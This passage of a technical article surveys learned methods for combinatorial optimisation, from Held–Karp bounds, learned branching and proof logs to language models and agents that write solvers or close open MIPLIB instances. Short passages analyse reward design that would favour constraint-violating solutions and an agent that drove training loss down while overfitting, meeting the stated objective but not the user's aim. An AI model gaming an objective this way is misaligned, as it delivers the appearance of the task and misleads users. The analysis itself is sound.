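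Anyone who has the multipliers can check the bound by computing one spanning tree, without trusting the program that found them. *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents* (2026) makes the same point about lower bounds from duality in general. The check needs exact arithmetic, because rounding errors could push the bound above the true optimum. If the distances are whole numbers, rounding the multipliers to whole numbers makes the arithmetic exact, and the bound stays valid because any multipliers give a valid bound.

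With the best multipliers, the Held–Karp bound equals the length of the shortest fractional solution that satisfies all subtour constraints. On large uniform maps, this is within about 1% of the optimal length. On Hougardy and Zhong's maps it is close to three quarters of the optimal length, so the bound could certify even an optimal tour only as being within about 33% of the optimum. Wolsey proved in 1980 that on metric instances the Christofides tour is never more than 1.5 times as long as the best Held–Karp bound, so the certificate for that tour can't be worse than 50%.

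Independent set has neither a useful approximation ratio nor an upper bound that is both tight and easy to compute. A standard upper bound is the largest total obtained by giving each node a fraction between 0 and 1 so that the fractions at the two ends of every edge add up to at most 1. Giving every node 1/2 always meets these conditions, so the bound is at least 1,500 on a graph with 3,000 nodes. On the random graphs of that size with average degree 100, KaMIS found independent sets of about 201 nodes. These sets are probably close to optimal, but the bound can prove only that they are at least 13% of the optimum. Stronger bounds exist but take much longer to compute.

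### Networks that tighten the bound

Finding good multipliers takes many rounds, and an exact solver has to do it repeatedly during its search. Parjadis and colleagues trained a graph neural network to predict the multipliers directly. Training needs no solved instances because it maximises the bound itself. The bound's derivative with respect to a city's multiplier is the number of links at that city in the current 1-tree, minus 2.

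They used the predictions as starting points for Held and Karp's procedure in the first ten levels of a branch-and-bound search. Each run had a 30-minute time limit. The table gives the average remaining gap on instances that the solver didn't finish.

| Maps | Standard multipliers | Learned starting multipliers |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 100 cities | 0.88% | 0.48% |
| Uniform, 200 cities | 1.82% | 0.59% |
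| Clustered, 100 cities | 0.19% | 0.08% |
| Clustered, 200 cities | 0.68% | 0.38% |
| Hougardy and Zhong's hard maps | 0.32% | 0.31% |

On uniform maps with 100 cities, the network increased the number of instances the solver finished from 41 to 46 out of 50 and reduced the average time by 11%. On the hard maps it made almost no difference.

On clustered maps of 200 cities, networks trained on other kinds of map left gaps of 0.49% to 0.61%, compared with 0.38% for the network trained on clustered maps and 0.68% without a network. The change in distribution loosened the bounds but could not make them invalid.

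### Letting the network affect only the speed

A network that chooses where an exact solver splits its search can't make the final answer wrong either. Suppose the solver splits on whether the tour uses a particular edge. The two halves together contain every tour, whichever edge the network picks. The solver discards a half only on the basis of a valid bound, so it never discards a tour better than the one it returns. The search also ends eventually, because each split settles one more edge.

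The running time has no such protection. Suppose ten yes-or-no decisions are enough to settle an instance. A solver that splits on those ten examines at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ cases. If a network first picks 20 irrelevant decisions, the solver may have to repeat this work in each of $2^{20}$ branches, for a total of more than a billion cases.

A user can limit this damage by running the solver's default version alongside the learned one and stopping when either finishes. The total computation is then at most about twice what the faster version needs alone. This is the same idea as keeping the better of two tours. Running both versions doesn't help on instances that are slow for both.

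Many of these networks learn to imitate strong branching, according to *Sequence-Structured Decision Learning for Branch-and-Bound in Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2026). Strong branching computes the bounds that many possible splits would give and picks the most promising split. This keeps the search small, but each choice is slow, and a network can approximate it faster. *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Exact Classical Solvers* (2025) describes such a network inside the solver SCIP and confirms that the solver stays exact.

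The gains depend on the instances. Ben Mhamed, Kamal-Idrissi and El Fallah Seghrouchni (2025), in *Learning Branching Policies for MILPs with Proximal Policy Optimization*, write that imitation learning tends to overfit and struggles with unfamiliar structures. They trained their network with reinforcement learning instead, and it often needed a smaller search than other learned rules, particularly on out-of-distribution instances. The more powerful networks in *Branching Strategies Based on Subgraph GNNs* (2025) can in theory distinguish more cases, but on many realistic instances they ran out of memory or made the solver slower than simpler networks did.

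### Checking what a network discards

A network could save far more time by deleting parts of an instance before the search begins, but a wrong deletion can remove every optimal solution. *CASP* (Li and Hai, 2026) lets a network propose deletions but accepts only those that pass a check.

In the knapsack problem, for example, a network predicts which items are in no optimal packing. To check one of these predictions, a program can force the item into the knapsack, allow fractions of all the others, and compute the highest possible value. If that value is lower than the value of a packing already found, the program can safely discard the item.

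Li and Hai trained a classifier on knapsack instances in which an item's value had little or nothing to do with its size, and then tested it on instances in which the two were closely related. Without the check, its deletions ruled out the optimum on 97.9% of the instances and lost up to 26.2% of the value. The check prevented any loss on all 48 instances, but it accepted only 3.8% of the proposed deletions on one kind of unfamiliar instance and none on the other, which made the network nearly useless.

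Even on familiar instances, the unchecked deletions ruled out the optimum 83% of the time. The loss in solution quality on these instances was always below 0.15%, so a test of average loss would hardly have revealed the problem.

The checks for set cover allow some loss, and their guarantee can become meaningless on large instances. The program first solves a relaxed version of the problem that allows fractions of sets. If each element lies in at most $f$ sets, at least one of the sets containing it must have a fraction of $1/f$ or more. Keeping only the sets that reach this threshold therefore still covers every element, at no more than $f$ times the optimal cost. On a railway instance with 63,009 sets, this rule removed 99.5% of them. The whole procedure took about 19 seconds instead of 530 and returned a cost of 176, compared with an optimum of 174. But $f$ was 7,753, so the guarantee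 allowed a cost thousands of times the optimum. The cost of the relaxed solution is also a lower bound for the instance and should give a far better certificate.

### Proofs that a separate program can check

An exact solver's answer is only as reliable as its code, which may run to hundreds of thousands of lines. A proof log removes the need to trust that code, because the solver records each deduction in the log and a much smaller program checks them.

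Take the formula

$$(x \text{ or } y) \text{ and } (x \text{ or not } y) \text{ and } (\text{not } x \text{ or } z) \text{ and } (\text{not } x \text{ or not } z)$$

The log needs only two lines. The first records that $x$ must be true. To check it, the program assumes that $x$ is false, in which case the first clause requires $y$ to be true and the second requires it to be false. The second line records that the formula is unsatisfiable, because with $x$ true, the third clause requires $z$ to be true and the fourth requires it to be false. These checks are the same whether or not a network suggested starting with $x$.

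For optimisation, the log can record every split and the multipliers that prove the bound for each part the solver discarded. Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy published such a format for integer programming in 2017. The main drawback is size. Heule, Kullmann and Marek's 2016 log for a problem about Pythagorean triples took up about 200 terabytes. Poor choices by a network make a log longer, and checking it can take as long as the search itself.

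Some instances have short proofs of optimality. In vertex cover, the linear programming relaxation has an optimal solution that gives every node a value of 0, 1/2 or 1, and some optimal cover contains all the nodes with value 1 and none with value 0. If few nodes have value 1/2, a program can try every combination of them. Li and Hai's program used this method to produce a checkable proof of optimality on all 30 graphs they had constructed to have few such nodes. But on a collection of 97 benchmark graphs, the reduction made the problem smaller on only 12.

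### Consistency and robustness

Algorithms with predictions use a prediction of unknown quality and come with a proof of how much it can help or hurt. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024; first presented in 2018) evaluates such algorithms by two numbers. For a minimisation problem, an algorithm is $\beta$-consistent if its objective value is at most $\beta$ times the optimum when the prediction is perfect, and $\gamma$-robust if its objective value is at most $\gamma$ times the optimum however bad the prediction is.

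A simple example is ski rental. Renting skis costs 1 a day and buying them costs $b$. The skier doesn't know how long the season will last, but has a forecast. With hindsight, the lowest possible cost is the smaller of $b$ and the number of days in the season.

A skier who trusts the forecast completely buys on the first day if the forecast is at least $b$ days, and otherwise never buys. This is optimal if the forecast is right. But if skis cost 100, the forecast is 99 days and the season lasts 10,000, the skier pays 10,000 instead of 100.

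Now suppose the skier plans to buy at time $T$. The worst that can happen is that the season ends just after the purchase, when the skier has paid $T + b$:

- If $T \le b$, the best cost was $T$, and the ratio is $1 + b/T$.
- If $T \ge b$, the best cost was $b$, and the ratio is $1 + T/b$.

To keep the ratio at or below a chosen limit $r$, the skier must therefore buy within the interval

$$\frac{b}{r-1} \ \le\ T \ \le\ b\,(r-1)$$

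as *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) also states. If the forecast is for a long season, the skier should buy as early as the interval allows. If the forecast is right, the cost is then $b + b/(r-1)$, and dividing by $b$ gives a consistency of $r/(r-1)$.

With $r = 2$, the skier must buy when the rent paid equals the price, whatever the forecast. With $r = 3$ and skis priced at 100, the skier buys on day 50 or day 200 depending on the forecast, and the consistency is 1.5. Lowering the consistency to 1.1 raises the robustness to 11. No fixed plan avoids this trade-off, because every plan is a choice of the buying day $T$. Choosing the day at random improves both values, for example to a consistency of about 1.27 and a robustness of about 2.54. Wei and Zhang proved in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*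 (2020) that no algorithm can improve the trade-off further.

In the ski-rental problem, the skier has to trade performance when the prediction is good against the guarantee when it is bad, because money spent on rent can't be recovered. A program that plans a route has the whole instance in advance, so it can try the prediction, also run a classical algorithm, and keep the better result. It can therefore be nearly optimal when the prediction is good and keep the classical algorithm's ratio when the prediction is bad, using only extra computing time.

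### Predictions of which items to choose

*Approximation Algorithms for Combinatorial Optimization with Predictions* (Antoniadis, Eliáš and colleagues, 2024) applies this to selection problems, where the aim is to choose a valid set of items with the lowest total weight. The prediction is a set $\hat X$ of items that need not be a valid solution. The method sets the weight of every predicted item to zero and runs a classical algorithm with approximation ratio $\rho$ on the changed instance.

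Let $X^*$ be an optimal solution of weight $c^*$. Let $\eta^+$ be the total weight of the items that the prediction wrongly includes, and $\eta^-$ the weight of those it misses. The cost of the result has two parts:

1. Predicted items cost at most the weight of the whole prediction, which is $c^* - \eta^- + \eta^+$.
2. On the changed instance, $X^*$ costs only $\eta^-$, because its other items are free. The algorithm's solution costs at most $\rho$ times that, so its unpredicted items cost at most $\rho\,\eta^-$.

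Adding these and dividing by $c^*$ gives a ratio of at most

$$1 + \frac{\eta^+ + (\rho - 1)\,\eta^-}{c^*}$$

For vertex cover, $\rho$ is 2. If the smallest cover has 100 nodes and the prediction includes five wrong nodes and omits ten correct ones, the result has at most 115 nodes. However bad the prediction is, a second run on the original weights gives a cover of at most 200 nodes. Antoniadis and colleagues proved that, assuming the Unique Games Conjecture, no polynomial-time algorithm for vertex cover can improve on this dependence on the errors.

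For independent set, a similar method guarantees a fraction $1 - (\eta^+ + \eta^-)/c^*$ of the optimum, which is 85% when the errors total 15% of $c^*$. Classical algorithms guarantee almost nothing for this problem, so falling back on one after a bad prediction gives no useful guarantee. The user also can't calculate the method's guarantee for a given instance, because measuring the errors requires the optimal solution.

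The method doesn't carry over directly to Christofides and Serdyukov's algorithm, because setting some distances to zero can break the triangle inequality. *Learning-Augmented Approximation for Unrelated-Machines Makespan Scheduling* (2026) points out that the method also doesn't cover some scheduling problems, because their objective is the finishing time of the busiest machine rather than a total weight.

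Antoniadis and colleagues tested a refined version that divides the weight of predicted edges by a number $\alpha$ instead of setting it to zero, which guarantees a ratio of $2\alpha$ whatever the prediction. They used 199 hard Steiner tree instances with about 27,000 nodes on average. A classical algorithm with ratio 2 took 34 milliseconds on average and returned trees about 17% heavier than the best known. The prize-winning solver CIMAT took about ten seconds to find its first solution. With good predictions, the new method came close to CIMAT's results in about the same time as the classical algorithm. With $\alpha$ up to 2, it was never much worse than the classical algorithm, even with bad predictions. The learned predictions came from nine solved instances on the same graph, so the experiment tested recurring instances, not unfamiliar ones.

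*Preference-Based Gradient Estimation for ML-Guided Approximate Combinatorial Optimization* (Mielke, Bauknecht and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to rescale edge weights in a similar way. The classical algorithm then ensures a valid solution, but its approximation ratio applies to the rescaled weights. A user who wants the ratio to hold for the original weights still needs to run the algorithm on the original graph.

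### Using parts of a bad prediction

Keeping the better of two complete answers discards whatever is right in the worse one. Li and Hai compared this method with a filter that uses a predicted item only if the relaxed solution also assigns it a large enough fractional value. In vertex cover, when half of the predictions were wrong, keeping the better answer gave covers that were 32% too large on average, compared with 3% for the filter.

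The prediction may contribute little to such a result. In set cover, a rule that used only the relaxed solution was 2.3% above the optimum, compared with 1.0% for the filter with 5% noise and 6.1% with 50% noise. When Li and Hai used a trained graph network for vertex cover, the filter reduced the network's excess over the optimum on unfamiliar graphs from 33% to about 4%, but the rule did equally well without a network.

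They also object to predicting solutions at all. A network that could reliably point to a near-optimal solution would already have solved the problem, so prediction only moves the difficulty elsewhere. Antoniadis and colleagues accept that the computation has to happen somewhere, but argue that it happens during training and is worthwhile when a firm solves many similar instances. This is a good answer for recurring instances, but it is no reason to expect accurate predictions on new kinds.

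### Maximum cut with noisy hints

*Max-Cut with ε-Accurate Predictions* (Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues, 2024) shows that an algorithm can improve on the 0.878 approximation ratio for maximum cut using hints that are barely better than random. Each hint gives a node's side of an optimal cut and is correct with probability $1/2 + \varepsilon$. The algorithm's average ratio exceeds 0.878 by order $\varepsilon^4$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

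The argument depends on how many neighbours each node has. If a node has many more than $1/\varepsilon^2$ neighbours, the errors in their hints largely average out, so the algorithm can estimate how many neighbours lie on each side of the optimal cut. It then uses linear programming to find a cut that fits these estimates. If nodes have at most $d$ neighbours, an existing algorithm beats 0.878 by about $1/d^2$. The two cases meet where $d$ is about $1/\varepsilon^2$, which gives an improvement of about $\varepsilon^4$.

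The improvement is tiny. With hints that are right 60% of the time, $\varepsilon^4$ is 0.0001. Hints that are never wrong but cover only a random fraction $\varepsilon$ of the nodes help more. For these, the ratio is about

$$0.858 + 0.142\,(2\varepsilon - \varepsilon^2)$$

which passes 0.878 once the hints cover 7% or 8% of the nodes.

Both results assume that the hints for any two nodes are independent. A network's errors on an unfamiliar graph probably aren't independent, since one misleading feature can affect a whole region. The bound of Antoniadis and colleagues holds even if the errors are in the worst possible places. For maximum cut, also running Goemans and Williamson's algorithm keeps the average ratio at 0.878 or above, however wrong the hints are.

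### Detecting unfamiliar instances

A firm could also try to recognise unfamiliar instances and send only those to a classical solver. A shift detector might compare the number of customers, the distances between neighbours and the vehicle capacity with their ranges in the training data. Using a detector takes less time than running both solvers on every instance, but the firm loses the guarantee whenever the detector misses an unfamiliar instance.

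*Infeasibility Aware Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports results for a related kind of detector, a language model trained to recognise instances that have no valid solution. On unfamiliar instances of one problem, the model recognised only 75.6% of those without a solution, although it correctly classified 99.8% of those with one. If a firm received ten unfamiliar instances a day, a shift detector with the same miss rate would miss two or three of them.

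Some bad instances may look normal. Geisler and colleagues caused failures by adding at most five cities to an ordinary map, which would hardly change any summary of the map. A detector that flags unusual instances also raises false alarms, because a network can do well on some of them.

If a neural solver's tour is within 3% of a valid lower bound, it is within 3% of the optimal length, even on a map unlike the training data. If it is 30% above the bound, either the tour is poor or the bound is weak, and the program can run a classical solver to look for a better tour. Doing this whenever the gap exceeds a chosen limit ensures that no neural tour above that limit is accepted. But where bounds are weak, as for independent set, nearly every instance would go to the classical solver.

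## Language models that write and run optimisation algorithms

People use language models for optimisation in several ways. They can give a model one instance as text and ask for the solution, or ask it to write an algorithm that they then run on instances the model never received. They can also give a single instance to an AI agent, a language model that can run programs and search the web, which designs and runs a method for that instance alone.

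Unfamiliar instances affect these uses differently. A model that prints solutions can do badly on them, like any other neural solver. A written algorithm's performance on them depends on the test instances or problem description the model had while writing it. An agent's method has to work on only one instance, so failure on others doesn't matter, but the agent may not find a method that works.

### Models that print a solution

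Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers*, trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to read a problem instance as text and write a solution as text. For the TSP, the input gives each city's coordinates and its two nearest neighbours. The output lists the cities in visiting order, followed by the tour's length.

Kool and colleagues' solver blocks cities that the tour has already visited, but a language model can write any number next, including that of a visited city. Jiang and colleagues report that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, produced valid solutions only about half the time on problems with fewer than 30 nodes.

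Their own model first learned to imitate solutions from specialised solvers such as LKH. After this stage, most of its invalid solutions broke a constraint only slightly, for instance by loading a vehicle just above its capacity. Reinforcement learning then rewarded each readable solution $x$ with

$$\sum_i \omega_i\, c_i(x) + \frac{\alpha}{1+g(x)}$$

plus a fixed amount for following the output format. Here $c_i(x)$ is 1 if the solution satisfies constraint $i$ and 0 otherwise, $g(x)$ is the optimality gap, and $\omega_i$ and $\alpha$ are weights.

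Suppose an overloaded vehicle makes the routes 5% shorter than the best valid ones. Then $g$ is −0.05 and the last term is about $1.05\alpha$, which is higher than its value for the optimal valid solution. Unless the weight on the capacity constraint is greater than about $0.05\alpha$, training favours overloading.

For each new instance, the model samples several solutions and a program keeps the best. Average gaps on seven problems ranged from 1.03% to 8.20%, smaller than those of much larger general-purpose models and some common heuristics. For the TSP, though, anyone who can produce the training data already has LKH, a better solver. The language model's main advantage is that users can describe a problem in words without writing code.

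The training data covered a range of sizes and layouts, which should make the model less sensitive to changes in either. A firm would still have to test the model on its own orders, because the model prints a tour without a bound on how much longer it is than the shortest one.

### Evolving programs and hard instances together

Evolutionary program search uses a language model to write solvers instead of solutions:

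1. The model writes several programs for the problem.
2. A computer runs each program on a fixed set of instances and records its average gap.
3. The model receives some of the better programs, in some systems with written comments on why one beat another, and writes variations on them.
4. The search discards the weakest programs and returns to step 2.

FunSearch and ReEvo, two of the agents in FrontierCO, work roughly like this, and so does EoH. The language model's weights never change. Selection replaces training, so the instances in step 2 act as the training distribution. If those instances are all uniform maps, the search may favour a rule that works only on uniform maps.

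Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ACEvo*, replace the fixed instances with a second population of programs, each of which generates instances. The aim is to find

$$\min_{h}\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\text{gap of } h \text{ on } g(z)\big]$$

where $h$ is a solver program, $g$ is a generator program and $z$ is a random seed. The search alternates between changing solvers to reduce the gap and changing generators to increase it. Nikoleit and colleagues also evolved programs that output bad instances, but the algorithms they attacked stayed the same throughout.

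The formula resembles worst-group training, except that the language model creates the kinds of map, so nobody has to list them in advance. The formula has the same weakness on rare maps because it averages over each generator's output.

The table gives the average gaps of two earlier program-search methods on standard TSP maps and on the maps that ACEvo evolved.

| Cities | FunSearch, standard | FunSearch, evolved | EoH, standard | EoH, evolved |
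|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.74% | 10.00% | 1.58% | 10.50% |
| 500 | 0.99% | 13.26% | 2.14% | 13.62% |
| 700 | 1.63% | 9.29% | 2.91% | 9.55% |
| 900 | 2.13% | 9.69% | 3.30% | 10.13% |

On standard maps of 400 and 500 cities, FunSearch's gap was less than half of EoH's, but on the evolved maps the two performed almost equally badly.

ACEvo's solver had smaller gaps on the evolved maps, but this comparison favours it because the maps came from the search that produced it, so only it had adapted to maps of this kind. A fairer test would evolve new maps against each finished solver. On standard maps of 1,000 cities, ACEvo's solver had a gap of 1.66%, practically the same as the 1.65% of KGLS, a hand-designed heuristic. Evolving against hard maps therefore did little harm to its performance on ordinary ones.

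### One query, one algorithm

Newer models can write a good algorithm without any evolutionary search. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (Baek, 2026) tested this on three types of problem from operations research, the mathematical study of business decisions. Inventory problems are about how much to reorder, queueing problems about which queue each server should work on next, and assortment problems about which products to offer to maximise expected revenue. Assortment is a choice from a finite set, like the problems discussed so far, but the other two require a rule that makes a new decision every time the situation changes.

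Baek's prompt described the problem without suggesting a method. In one version, the model received a single instance. In the other, it received a description of a class of problems with broad parameter ranges, and had to return a program that could handle any instance in the class. That program could not call a language model and had about 30 seconds to produce a solution for each instance. The model never received the evaluation instances in this version, so the written description took the place of a training distribution.

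The table shows the average improvement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol over the best earlier method on each instance. A zero for the small queueing networks means the model matched the exact optimum.

| Problem | Instances | Separate query for each instance | One program for the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory, fixed delivery time | 19 | 1.32% | 1.27% |
| Inventory, random delivery time | 7 | 1.55% | 0.60% |
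| Inventory, two suppliers | 6 | 0.00% | −0.03% |
| Inventory, warehouse with ten stores | 2 | 22.78% | 11.21% |
| Small queueing networks | 7 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Reentrant lines, where jobs return to the same station | 6 | 5.50% | 5.00% |
| Assortment, three customer models | 3,393 (156 for separate queries) | 0.00% | 0.00% |

A program written for the whole class of instances sometimes did better than a policy designed for a single instance. On the reentrant line with five stations, the program's cost was 6.3% below that of the earlier method, while the cost of the policy designed for that line was 0.5% above it.

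This approach also saves a lot of computation. In the earlier inventory study, automatic tuning of a reinforcement-learning method tried about 250 combinations of settings at about 24 processor-hours each, or about 6,000 processor-hours in total. GPT-5.6 Sol took ten minutes to write its program for fixed delivery times, and the program then took an average of three seconds to prepare a policy for each instance.

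### When the problem class is too broad

For the small queueing networks and the reentrant lines, Baek used separate queries for each type of network. Baek also asked for a single program covering all networks with up to seven servers and 21 queues. The next table gives the cost above the exact optimum for the first two networks and above the best earlier method for the other two.

| Network | Program for this type of network | Program for all types |
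|---|---|---|
| Criss-cross, balanced, heavy load | 0.002% | 82.7% |
| N-model | 0.003% | 98.2% |
| Reentrant line, 2 stations | 1.1% | 9.5% |
| Reentrant line, 7 stations | −0.1% | 0.1% |

Every network in the table fits the broad description, so none was out of distribution in the usual sense. The model returned a sensible general rule, but the small networks needed thresholds specific to their layout. Programs written for one type of network used dynamic programming to solve the problem almost exactly on those small networks. Users can avoid some of these failures by describing the problem more narrowly. Thyssens and colleagues similarly recommend training a neural network on one realistic distribution.

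### Testing and reading the programs

The model's training data may have included the benchmark instances or their solutions. Baek therefore ran the same programs, unchanged, on new instances. GPT-5.6 Sol's inventory programs beat the best tuned heuristic on every new instance, including some with delivery times outside the original range. When delivery times were fixed, the program from GPT-5.1, released eight months earlier, produced inventory costs that were on average 98.4% higher than the heuristic's.

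The perfect assortment results are less impressive than they look. In all 628 instances of one family, the products fall into two types, and products of the same type differ only in price. An optimal selection takes the most expensive products of each type, so a program only has to decide how many of each type to include. With 100 products of each type, that leaves $101^2 = 10{,}201$ options, compared with $2^{200}$ possible sets of products. Baek found this regularity and generated new instances without it. The programs did well on those too, but so did a simple greedy method with local search.

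Anyone can read these programs, which is a real advantage over network weights. GPT-5.6 Sol's inventory program orders

$$\min\big\{\bar q,\ \max(0,\ T - m + k s)\big\}$$

units, where $\bar q$ is the largest permitted order, $m$ is the expected stock just before the new order arrives, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that stock. The program sets the target $T$ and the safety factor $k$ by simulation for each instance. With $k = 0$, this is a rule that researchers had already analysed. The added term reduced costs on all 19 instances, by 0.45% on average. The program for reentrant lines turned out to be a small variation on a scheduling rule from 2005, which performs just as well once tuned.

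Baek proves no worst-case guarantee for these programs, and reading their code doesn't establish one. A related inventory rule, which also limits the size of each order, is guaranteed to cost at most 2.33 times the optimum. A user who wants this guarantee can simulate the program and the rule on the instance and use whichever is cheaper. The guarantee then holds up to simulation error.

The same prompt can also produce different programs. Baek repeated each query ten times, and three of the 100 programs didn't work. On the reentrant lines, all ten programs beat the earlier method, by between 1.4% and 5.0%. The 5.0% in the main results is the top of that range, so a user who runs the query once should expect somewhat less.

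When GPT-5.6 Sol could not run code while writing, its inventory programs were almost as good as those it wrote when it could, because the programs tune themselves when they receive an instance. Its program for the N-model became much worse, with a cost 9.74% above the optimum instead of 0.003%.

### An agent for a single open problem

MIPLIB is a public library of mixed-integer linear programs. Solving one means finding values for variables, some of which must be whole numbers, that minimise a weighted sum of the variables and satisfy linear constraints. The TSP, bin packing and many scheduling problems can take this form. A MIPLIB instance is open if nobody has proved which solution is optimal.

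To close an open instance, one needs both a solution and a matching lower bound. As a tiny example, take whole numbers $x$ and $y$, neither of them negative, and minimise $x + y$ subject to

$$2x + y \ge 5, \qquad x + 2y \ge 5$$

The solution $x = y = 2$ has objective value 4, so the optimum is at most 4. Adding the two constraints gives $3x + 3y \ge 10$, so $x + y$ is at least $3\tfrac{1}{3}$. Since $x + y$ must be a whole number, it is at least 4, so the solution is optimal. On real instances, a proof may combine thousands of constraints with different weights and split the problem into many cases.

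Rybin (2026), in *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ten open problems from this library, along with problems from several others. A single agent worked on each problem, for 30 minutes on average. Rybin prompted each agent to find the best possible lower and upper bounds and to design specialised algorithms.

Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization challenges* (2026) lists the results of an initial series of five.

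| Instance | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| assign1-10-4 | 11 minutes | Proved optimal |
| bppc6-06 | 20 minutes | Proved optimal |
| bab3 | 34 minutes | Proved optimal |
| momentum3 | 150 minutes | Better solution and better lower bound |
| comp12-2idx | 150 minutes | No improvement |

The bab3 instance, which concerns routes for work crews, has 393,800 variables. For bppc6-06, a cutting and packing problem, the commercial solver Gurobi took about 11 hours on 48 processor threads in 2019 to find a solution with an objective value of 208, but there was no proof that it was optimal. Astra supplied the proof in 20 minutes, so the two times measure different tasks.

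Astra also solved ten open semidefinite programs, and Rybin found that it could handle problems with millions of variables. According to Rybin, Anthropic had reported similar results on MIPLIB two weeks earlier using 300 agents running Claude Fable 5.2, while Astra needed only one agent with a short time limit.

### What the choice of problems implies

Rybin chose open problems that varied in size and application. The ones from MIPLIB had stayed open through nine years of work on commercial solvers, so solving them in minutes is remarkable. But choosing open problems selects the instances on which earlier solvers did worst, much as a search for adversarial instances does. The results therefore don't show that an agent beats Gurobi on the many instances that Gurobi solves quickly.

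A hand-designed local search had already improved the best known solutions to ten open instances, according to Local-MIP's *MIPLIB Benchmark Records*. Astra's strongest results are proofs of optimality, which local search can't provide.

The agents could search the internet, and the literature already contained optimal solutions to a few of the problems. An agent that found one would still have needed a lower bound to prove it optimal. Looking up earlier results is sensible when a firm wants its problem solved, but it makes the experiment harder to interpret only as a measure of how well the agent designs algorithms.

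An agent can also do well on the stated objective without producing what the user wants. Rybin asked Astra to minimise the training loss of an image-recognition network with 4.6 million parameters. The loss fell and the network classified every training image correctly, but its accuracy on new images was about 70%, compared with 85% for a standard baseline. A lower bound on the training loss wouldn't have revealed this, because it applies only to the objective in the prompt.

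### Checking the agent's bounds

A computer can quickly check the solution to bab3 by substituting its values into the 23,069 constraints, and MIPLIB provides a program that does this. Lower bounds are harder to check, and how to check them depends on how the agent obtained them. Rybin describes Astra's answers as a mixture of custom heuristics, tree searches, ingenious proofs and calls to open-source linear programming solvers.

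If a bound comes from adding up weighted constraints, as in the small example, the agent can list the weights and anyone can repeat the sum in exact arithmetic. If it comes from a tree search, the agent has to produce a proof log. A proof assistant such as Lean can check a written mathematical argument once someone has translated it into Lean.

Without such a record, the user has to trust a program that an agent wrote in half an hour for one instance. If one of its rules wrongly discards part of the search space, the program can miss a better solution and report that none exists. Commercial solvers can have such errors too, but they have run on far more instances.

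A user can look for these errors by running the program on smaller instances whose optimum an exact solver has found. For bppc6-06, the user could also withhold the known solution, whose objective value is 208, and have the program search for any solution below 210. If the program reports that none exists, it has a bug. Passing such tests makes an error less likely but doesn't replace a checked proof.

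### What hardness theory still limits

The same hardness results apply to a polynomial-time algorithm whether a person or a language model wrote it. Because the Unique Games Conjecture is now a theorem, P ≠ NP implies that no model can write a polynomial-time program that guarantees more than 87.8% of the best cut on every graph.

An agent and its language model together also form a polynomial-time algorithm, possibly a randomised one, if the agent's time limit grows polynomially with the size of the instance. Under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, they must therefore fail to find the optimum within the limit on some instances.

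If NP ≠ coNP, some instances have no proof of optimality short enough to check in polynomial time, so even an agent with unlimited time couldn't always provide one. Hardness theory doesn't identify these instances, and how long an instance has stayed open can be a poor guide to how hard its optimum is to prove. Astra took 20 minutes on bppc6-06, which had been open for nine years.

Whether an agent is practical depends on how often its user needs a new answer. Half an hour per instance is very little time for designing a factory, but a firm that solves 1,000 instances a day would need 500 hours of agent time every day. A program that takes three seconds per instance would finish in 50 minutes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens, the pieces of text that a model writes. If 300 agents each wrote a million tokens,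 the output alone would cost $12,000, which could be worthwhile for one large investment decision but not for planning a morning's deliveries.
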